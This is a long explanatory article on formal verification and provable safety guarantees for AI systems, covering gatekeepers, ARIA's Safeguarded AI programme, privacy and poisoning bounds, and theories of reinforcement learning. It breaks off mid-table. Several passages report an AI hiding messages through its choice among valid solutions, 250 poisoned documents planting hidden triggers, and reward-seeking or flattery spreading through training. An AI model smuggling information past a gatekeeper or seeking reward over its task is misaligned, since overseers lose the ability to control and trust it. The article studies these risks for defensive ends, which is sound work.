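In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification was very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. In the debate that followed, a participant who favours programs that carry their own proofs gave two examples of where the difficulty begins.

The first is a program that must never run two motors at the same time in opposite directions. Write 1 for forward, −1 for reverse and 0 for off. If m₁(t) and m₂(t) are the commands to the motors at time t, the property is

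m₁(t) × m₂(t) ≠ −1 for every t.

Both commands are variables in the program, so the programmer can annotate the code and prove that the formula holds for every input. If an electrician connects one motor backwards, the theorem will still be true of the commands but not of the motors.

The second example is a program that must never trigger a bug, known or unknown, in a server on the internet running version 5.1.32 of the MySQL database software. Ordinary requests might trigger a bug just by arriving in a certain order, and the programmer cannot list the orders to forbid without knowing the bug. A proof would need the full code of the server and of every other system the program might reach, along with a statement of how each should behave. The programmer could easily specify a ban on all network traffic, but then the program could not do its job.

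The two examples differ in whose code the proof requires. An author can prove that a program is safe from attackers using only that program's code, because a proof that holds for every input covers every attacker. Proving that the program won't harm other systems also requires the code of those systems. The server's owner could in principle prove, from the server's code alone, that no sequence of requests makes it misbehave. So when people worry about what an AI system might attack, it can be easier to prove something about the target than about the AI.

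### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a general framework for such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability that it fails to.

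| Part | In the tank example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The equation for the level and the limit on inflow | Measurements and expert review |
| Specification | The level never goes above 10 metres | A human decision about what matters |
| Verifier | The proof that the level stays at or below 9 | A mechanical check of each step |

A small program like Lean's kernel can check the proof, so even an untrusted AI can search for it. But no program can confirm that storms never add more than 1 metre a minute, or that overflow is the only thing worth preventing, so people have to trust the world model and the specification. That is why Dalrymple and colleagues want both in a form that outsiders can read and challenge.

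The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. Suppose a large neural network now decides how much to drain from the tank, up to 2 metres a minute. Before each decision takes effect, a simple gatekeeper program checks whether

h + 1 − d ≤ 10,

where h is the current level and d is the network's choice. If the check fails, the gatekeeper drains the full 2 metres instead, which brings a tank at 10 metres or less down to 9 or less. The tank never overflows, whatever the network does. The proof covers one inequality and one backup action, and leaves out the network's parameters entirely.

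Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none to specifications that hold in every possible world, as the formula about the motor commands does. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything humans want. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models come closest to the third of the eight levels, a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Verifiers range from no guarantee, through several kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three of the eleven verifier levels strong enough.

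Small errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 minutes (17 hours) and 37% after 10,000 minutes (about a week). One remedy is to approve a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again.

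Another safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. If the tank's gauge shows an inflow of 1.5 metres in a minute, the world model is wrong, and a backup controller can open an emergency drain. This helps if the error shows up before it does damage, but it would not have saved the tank that went from 7.9 to 10.9 metres in one minute.

### Does the framework only move the problem?

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. They proved nothing about the atmosphere, the hardware or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk. Removing that fifth would lower the failure rate from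 about 50% to 40%.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a similar point about the framework. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Errors can enter between any two of these. If an AI is proved safe relative to a world model, someone must still show that the world model matches reality, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks the problem has only been "moved around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

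Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker because it suggests only that such a model could exist inside an AI, not that people could read or audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

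The two sides argued most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the framework, had proposed machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson took this to require predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. He noted that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal needed something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

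Omohundro answered that he had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list W of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to satisfy

if the machine makes sequence s, then s is in W.

This is a property of the machine, like the formula about the motors, and stating it requires no biology. Biology is needed to decide which sequences go on the list. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will accept it, and the proof will still hold.

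Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replied that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she argued, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. That means checking pairs of proteins instead of simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledged that it is beyond current capabilities. It replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", which doesn't cover harm by other routes, such as a toxin or a crop disease.

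Hatfield-Dodds was unconvinced that anyone could produce such approximations without making them too loose to be useful, and wanted to see a demonstration. He also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the framework is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann's account of the limits partly supports this complaint. She recommended the framework for tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains. She wrote that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and that it does not aim to shape an advanced AI's goals. The framework therefore offers no way to state that a chatbot never deceives, or that it does no serious harm.

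### Which machine does the proof describe?

Dickson also asked how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine on the bench is the one a proof describes, and not a similar one with a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need continual physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but that addresses only part of the problem. In 2026, Ammann's list of open challenges still included giving people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

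Hatfield-Dodds also argued that verifying the AI itself is difficult, because verification tools cannot usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters, and a proof that ignores rounding would be irrelevant to the real model. Omohundro agreed that proofs about large transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would leave the network unverified and apply the idea of proof-carrying code to its solutions, with a gatekeeper that releases a solution only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets its specification.

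A solution can pass this check and still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI can convey 10 bits by choosing one of them. Ammann suggested also requiring a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical problems have more than one acceptable answer, so she would also allow a looser limit on how much information the choice can convey.

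Hatfield-Dodds doubted that people would keep AI behind such a gate, because explicit software will not match machine learning at everything, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. Omohundro accepted that tools are easy to turn into agents, and said this was the reason to secure the infrastructure that an agent might attack. His proposal therefore depends on proofs about servers and laboratory machines, whose intended behaviour people can state.

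Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling the world or writing specifications. AI systems have proved theorems since then, but that doesn't show whether they can help much with the other two tasks.

### Theorems without datasets

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, wants safety theorems that rest on general assumptions about the world and about people. For example, a theorem might assume that the world follows simple fundamental laws, that events on very different scales are largely independent, that a process can do only a limited amount of computation, and that humans are approximately rational in some defined sense. Kosoy disagrees with how some critics imagine a safety theorem, as one that mentions a particular dataset. Such a theorem would be hopeless to formulate and useless once the data changed.

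The theorem about gradient descent on convex losses already has this form, since its statement includes no data. Kosoy expects most results from such a theory to be qualitative, such as which factors make a system easier to attack. Researchers could make some of them quantitative by adding measurements.

Kosoy acknowledges that a theory of this kind is only as good as its assumptions. Her opponent in the exchange thought that realistic assumptions about biased humans would be very hard to formalise. He also thought it hopeless to prove that a system like MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people. Kosoy answered that developers would probably design systems to make proofs easier, and that some properties may hold for whole classes of designs. She suggested that humans might belong to a class of agents with a simple description, so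 that a theorem would not need a detailed list of their biases.

Kosoy sees proofs as one stage of a longer process. Theorists build models, researchers adjust them to fit experiments, and engineers track where the models differ from reality. Testing comes last, and after it everyone may have to return to an earlier stage. She also points out that once people can state the right theorem, they can ask an AI to prove it. With the AI provers of 2026, stating the theorem has become a larger share of the work. Nobody has yet proved from assumptions like Kosoy's that a deployed language model is honest.

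### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest public test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

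The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to use those tools, and applications. For the second part, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to create, and that he would probably not have selected any team.

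In 2026 ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects continued. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

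These reasons don't include a failure of the mathematics, but the funding did move towards properties that people can state. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic to let through. Its main property could be as simple as "if the firewall forwards a packet, the rules allow that packet". Proving that a power grid is safe, by contrast, requires a world model that includes weather, equipment and demand.

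In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for verified security software. The call document, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks through a network are a bounded problem because they consist only of bits sent to a machine. If engineers specify what the machine may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no flaw left to exploit. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, but ARIA expects AI to reduce the work such proofs require. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight funded projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

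ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attackers may omit real attacks, and that trusted components may fail. Each eight-week cycle therefore gives a team six weeks to build and verify its software, an independent group one week to try to break it, and the team a final week to review the results. ARIA also excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or compromise a supplier. It uses an estimate that attacks which do not rely on phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

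## Safety guarantees proved so far for training procedures and trained networks

Researchers have proved guarantees about privacy, tampered training data, accuracy on new data and resistance to small changes in an input, but not about honesty, which nobody has defined mathematically. A few of these guarantees cover networks with a billion parameters or more, but their proofs mostly treat the network as a black box. Proofs that follow the computation inside a network still work only for much smaller networks.

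### Training that hides each example

A language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, including somebody's phone number. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much any single example can affect the result. Let A be a training procedure that makes random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained networks,

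P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ.

Developers make δ tiny, so the protection depends mostly on ε. Suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's medical record was in the data. After studying the trained network, the attacker can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 99.97% sure if ε is 8.

In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google adapted gradient descent to give this guarantee for neural networks. Each training step works as follows:

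1. Pick a random batch, including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
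5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the result.

Clipping keeps Alice's record from changing the total by more than C, and the noise hides that change. Suppose C = 1, σ = 5, and her record moves the total from 0 to 1 in some direction. Without her record, the noise pushes the total to 15 or more about once in 740 steps. Even a total of exactly 15 is only about 1.8 times as likely with her record as without it, so an observer learns little about whether her record was used.

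Each training step reveals a little more about the data. If each step used the whole dataset, T steps would reveal as much as one step with the noise divided by √T, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 100 times as much noise per step to give the same guarantee as a single step. Training on random batches reveals less, because most steps don't use Alice's record. Nothing anyone does to the network after training can weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again.

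The guarantee holds for any network and any loss function, whether or not training converges. It also holds for any dataset, because clipping limits the effect of every example, however unusual. The convergence theorems, by contrast, assume a convex loss.

The noise makes the network less accurate. On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues got 98.3% accuracy without privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with ε at most 2. Google said it performed about as well as models trained without privacy about five years earlier.

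VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If 50 sequences mention Alice's address, the bound for all of them together involves e^(50ε), which is far too large to protect her. The model may well learn the address. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from lying, helping with a crime or repeating something a user typed into the conversation.

The code can also fail to match the proof. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published implementation of private training by testing how well they could tell from its output whether one example had been used in training. They found, with more than 99.99% confidence, that it did not give the privacy its creators claimed.

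### How much altered data can change

An attacker who can add material to the training data, for example by publishing web pages, may be able to change how the trained network behaves. Differential privacy limits this too, because a procedure that depends very little on any one example also depends little on a small group of them. If δ is 0, changing k examples multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on clean data produces a harmful network 1% of the time. With ten altered examples, the probability is at most 2.7%. With 47, the bound is above 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

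Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method in 2020 that uses voting instead of noise. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and outputs the most common answer. An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing an example affects just one network.

Suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph, with 150 votes for "cat", 70 for "dog" and 30 for other labels. Each altered example can change at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 80 by two. With 39 altered examples, "cat" still wins by 111 to 109 in the worst case, regardless of how the attacker altered them or how the networks work internally.

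The drawback is that each network trains on little data. With 250 networks, each gets only 200 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Levine and Feizi could guarantee that inserting nine images into the training data would not change the answers for at least half of the test images. For handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples, the guarantee held against more than 500 inserted images.

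These numbers are small compared with realistic attacks on language models. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To guarantee an answer against 250 documents by voting, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 1/500 of the data. The developer would also have to decide when two long answers count as the same vote.

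### From training data to new data

A network can do well on its training data and badly on new examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse it does on the new examples. The simplest one assumes the training procedure must return one of a finite set H of networks, and that the n training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones.

Take one network that somebody chose before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on the training data differs from its true error rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every network in H at once. The probability that any of them has a gap above t is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ, which here is the probability that the guarantee fails, and solving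 for t gives

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters has 1.6 billion bits, so |H| is 2^1,600,000,000 and ln|H| is about 1.1 billion. With a million examples, the bound is about 23.5. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so the theorem, though true, gives no useful guarantee here. A bound of 0.05 would require about 220 billion independent examples.

No proof can give a useful bound on the gap between training error and error on new data if the bound must cover every network and every dataset. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, and standard networks learned to match all of them. Their training error was zero, but no classifier can be expected to get below 90% error on new photographs labeled at random from ten classes. Any bound that applies to those networks must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage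 points. A useful bound has to depend on something that distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones.

One such thing is how far people can compress the trained network. Fix a compression format before training, and suppose the network takes b bits in it. The proof can then give more of the allowed failure probability to networks with short descriptions, which replaces ln|H| with b × ln 2. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound depends on the compressed size like this:

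| Compressed size | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 200 MB (no compression) | 23.5 |
| 1 MB | 1.67 |
| 100 KB | 0.53 |
| 10 KB | 0.17 |
| 1 KB | 0.05 |

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related approach, which adds noise to the parameters, to prove error bounds below 100% for networks with more parameters than training examples. The networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The proved bounds were roughly 16% to 22%, and the measured errors were about 3%.

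Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models in 2024. For a small version of GPT-2, they proved an average loss of at most about 12 bits per token on new documents, while random guessing over the vocabulary gives 15.6. The bound shows that the model learned something general, but it is far above the model's actual loss. Later that year they obtained meaningful bounds for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents, which makes the sample size n far larger. However, those bounds only cover how well the model would predict fresh next words after passages already in the training data, not after new passages.

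Another way to tighten a bound is to count networks that behave almost identically as one. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one parameter count separately in |H|, although their outputs may be indistinguishable. Statisticians count how many balls of radius r they need to cover all the functions a network can represent. Dudley's entropy integral adds up the square root of the logarithm of this number over all values of r. Statisticians can also restrict the count to functions close to the best one, which is where a good training procedure should end up. For some standard problems, including linear regression, this makes the bound shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so a hundred times more data makes it a hundred times smaller instead of ten.

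*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised this theory in Lean. People studied what Lean's mathematical library already contained, planned the proofs and split them into small lemmas, and the AI agent Claude Code wrote the formal proofs. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced around 30,000 lines of code. None of the code uses "sorry" or "axiom", the Lean commands for assuming a step without proving it.

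Much of the work went into details that textbooks leave out. For example, authors often prove an inequality for very smooth functions and then say that it extends to rougher ones. A Lean proof must also show that smooth functions can approximate the rougher ones closely enough. Zhang, Lee and Liu also found assumptions that standard textbooks use without stating.

The library yields the best known kind of rate for linear regression and for a version of it that limits the total size of the coefficients. It also gives AI provers checked lemmas to build on, but it does not yet contain a useful bound for a large neural network, and formalising the existing bounds would not make them tighter.

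All these bounds limit average error on data like the training data. If a model answers 99.9% of such questions safely, the bound does not identify the other 0.1%, and an attacker can look for them.

### Which habits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely, and developers want to predict which other behaviors will also become more common. Biologists address the same problem with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits spread in a population.

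Let s be a score for some trait of an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, which averages 1 over the model's current answers. If the answers keep their scores, the average of s changes by exactly

Cov(w, s),

the covariance between the factor and the trait. It is positive if answers that gain probability tend to have the trait more than others do.

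For example, suppose a model gives four answers to a maths question equally often. Two are correct and two are wrong. Both correct answers flatter the user, as does one of the wrong ones. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. Flattery rises from 75% of answers to 77.5%, even though the grader scored only the maths.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model trained on school maths problems, with a reward based only on correct answers. The traits were patterns of activity in the network's twelfth layer. Training normally changes such patterns, which adds a second term to the equation, so the experiment updated only the later layers and kept the scores fixed. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for how 15 of the patterns became more or less common. These changes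 levelled off early, while the model's maths kept improving.

The equation describes one training step at a time. Forecasting a whole run would require knowing how the covariance will change as the model learns, which the equation doesn't predict. Researchers also can't use it to determine whether deception correlates with reward in a particular training environment. They have to measure that by examining the model's answers, which is hard when the deception is convincing.

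Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about misaligned behaviour with measurable quantities, and then to change the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models.

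The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn the same reward either through a habit that works in only one environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. At the start, the general strategy is a thousandth as common as each habit. Each training step makes the strategies it rewards 1% more common relative to the rest, and 1,000 steps are split evenly between the environments.

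With one environment, the two strategies grow at the same rate, so the general one stays a thousandth as common as the habit. With two environments, each habit grows for 500 steps while the general strategy grows for all 1,000. The general strategy ends up about a seventh as common as each habit. With ten environments, it ends up nearly eight times as common. The calculation assumes that learning to please the grader in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true of real models.

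An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with its own toy model. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, no matter how rare it is at the start.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader favored one thing and its users wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so the Olmo result doesn't refute the framework, but it suggests that this kind of training isn't always enough to produce reward-seeking.

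Another theory, from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), predicts that training moves from simple strategies that miss much of the available reward to complex ones that miss little. In a small simulated grid world, the missed reward fell in sudden steps while a measure of the strategy's complexity rose. If this also happens in large models, developers could watch that measure for signs that a new strategy is forming.

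### What theorists still want to prove about training

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) list of open problems, *Learning Theory*, shows how far this work is from a safety guarantee. Some of the questions are basic, such as what effect the noise from small batches has, or why some learning rates work better than others. AISI also asks which choices of optimiser and network design make a model more likely to end up helpful or deceptive. AISI writes that without a theory of this, developers are "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error".

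A few of the problems call for explicit theorems. Developers often train a finished model further on new data, and this can weaken its safety training. AISI asks whether anyone can prove a limit on how fast the model loses its safety constraints, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

It also examines whether existing guarantees would hold in real training. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Some theorems about debate show that honesty is the best strategy at an equilibrium, where no participant can gain by changing strategy. These theorems guarantee nothing if training stops somewhere else, so they also need a convergence theorem showing that training reaches the equilibrium. Even then, a typical result guarantees honesty in all but a fraction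 ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000 and a system answers ten million questions a day, it can still give 1,000 dishonest answers a day, and in some settings a single one could be disastrous.

Many theorems about ideal learners assume an agent that considers every possible program, much like Levin's universal search, so they can't apply to anything people can run. AISI wants versions of these theorems for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies. It suggests looking for a restricted language of hypotheses in which the agent can compute the best plan in reasonable time, and cites Kosoy's proposals for one.

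### Tracking a range of inputs through a network

Interval propagation is the simplest way for a verifier to prove a property of a trained network. It starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every value the network computes from those inputs.

Take a tiny network with one input x:

h = ReLU(2x − 1) and y = 3h − x.

Suppose x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. This means 3h lies between 2.4 and 3.6. Subtracting x lowers this by 0.9 to 1.1, so y must lie between 1.3 and 2.7.

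The true range is smaller. Since 2x − 1 is always positive here, y = 3(2x − 1) − x = 5x − 3, which lies in [1.5, 2.5]. The method got 1.3 by combining the smallest h with the largest x, but h is smallest only when x is smallest. Interval propagation could not prove the safety property "y stays below 2.6", even though it is true.

The same error recurs at each further layer, on ranges that are already too wide. For example, a layer can turn two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, with constants added so that every ReLU stays on. Applying it twice gives 2a and 2b, apart from the constants, so the true ranges double. But interval propagation doubles the widths at each layer, because it doesn't track that both outputs depend on the same a and b. Its ranges are therefore twice as wide as the true ones after two layers, and 1,024 times as wide after 20.

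More precise methods such as CROWN keep track of these connections by bounding each number with linear functions of the input instead of constants. In the small example, this recovers 5x − 3 and therefore the exact range. The bounds become approximate again when a ReLU may be on or off. If its input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the best straight line above ReLU(z) is (z + 1)/2, which is too high by 0.5 at z = 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, but each split can double the work, which reflects the NP-hardness of the problem.

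Developers can also train a network to have narrow intervals. In 2022 Mark Müller and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, allowing every colour value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network classified about 52% of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the right answer for about 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 90% correctly, but with almost no such guarantees.

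In 2024, Philip Sosnin and colleagues showed how to apply intervals to a training run. Their method keeps a range for each parameter that includes every value it could take if an attacker altered a limited number of training examples. The ranges widen with each training step, as they do with each layer, so the method suits small networks and short runs.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional sets. A verifier usually has a few minutes to prove that a network has some property or to find an input that violates it.

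Many of the problems involve checking whether small changes to an image can alter its label. Others involve checking whether a controller keeps a machine within safe limits, or whether the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied give the right advice. The competition's networks range from these aircraft networks, with 300 ReLU nodes each, to VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties checked for VGG-16 are very limited, since they concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a large network can be easier to check than a small one if the property leaves most of its ReLU nodes permanently on or off.

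Adding noise can also make guarantees possible for larger networks. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, it cannot change unless the image changes by more than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the safe distance is about 0.5. The proof works for any classifier because it uses only the shape of the noise.

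On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, randomized smoothing guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images under any change up to a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, that is about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The method replaces each answer with a vote over as many as 100,000 noisy copies of the image. It estimates the probability of the winning answer from these copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

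The verifier may have bugs. In 2024 Xingjian Zhou and colleagues built networks with known but hard-to-find unsafe inputs, and showed that established verifiers declared some of these networks safe. TorchLean checks a verifier's certificate in Lean, so nobody has to trust the program that found the bounds.

George and colleagues define a network once in Lean, then interpret that definition using exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network, and intervals or linear functions for computing bounds. The size of every table of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. They also prove that backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, gives the correct derivative for every network built from the operations they support. Convergence theorems assume this step without proving it.

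TorchLean can also train networks, with Adam and other common optimisers, and it defines the attention mechanism used in language models. A guarantee about a language model is still not feasible, because the bounds become looser with depth. The proof also does not cover the fast programs that run on graphics chips, which George and colleagues list as parts that users have to trust.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

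Interval propagation treats every network the same way, whatever it has learned. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether people could get better proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They studied transformers with a single attention layer that read a few numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

With four numbers there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which was above 99.9% on average. But the proof gets 64 times longer with each extra number, so nobody could use this method for a language model.

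The networks had learned to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can use this to group the inputs, for example by their largest number and their last one, and check only the worst case in each group. One such proof needed work proportional to 64³, or about 262,000 cases, and still guaranteed an accuracy of about 98%. Even shorter proofs used simpler descriptions of the network's parameters but guaranteed only a little over 80%, and the shortest guaranteed much less.

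Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network. For proofs of similar length, a more accurate description of the network's mechanism gave a tighter guarantee.

Small, unstructured parts of the parameters limited the short proofs. Each table of parameters consists of a simple pattern plus small leftovers with no visible structure, which the description left out. Examining every leftover would make a proof long, so a short proof has to assume that they all shift the result in the worst direction. A hundred leftovers of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. The excess then compounds from one table to the next, much as it does between layers in interval propagation.

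Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, applied the approach to networks that compute products in small mathematical groups, such as the combined effect of two successive rearrangements of five objects. Neither of two plausible earlier explanations of how these networks work led to a useful proof. A proof based on a new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about 30% of the time it took to try every input. For the other 55%, the guarantee was weaker, and the proof alone could not show whether the explanation was wrong for those networks or the worst-case assumptions were too pessimistic.

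## Estimating a network's behaviour from an explanation of it

The short proofs about small transformers gave weak guarantees because they had to assume that everything they left out pushed the result in the worst direction. Someone who wants an estimate instead of a guarantee could assume that most of the omitted effects cancel out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks and looks for estimates of this kind. These estimates can be wrong, but anyone who finds the mistake can correct the argument and get a new estimate.

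### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument derives an estimate from the structure of a problem, using some unproved assumptions. The most common assumption is the presumption of independence, under which we treat two events as independent and multiply their probabilities if we know of no connection between them.

Number theorists have long argued this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, or roughly 1 in 14 near a million. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n below a million predicts 6,247 pairs.

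But they are not independent. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. Two independent numbers both avoid the multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, while n and n + 2 both avoid them with probability 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Each further prime makes a smaller correction:

| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
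|---|---|
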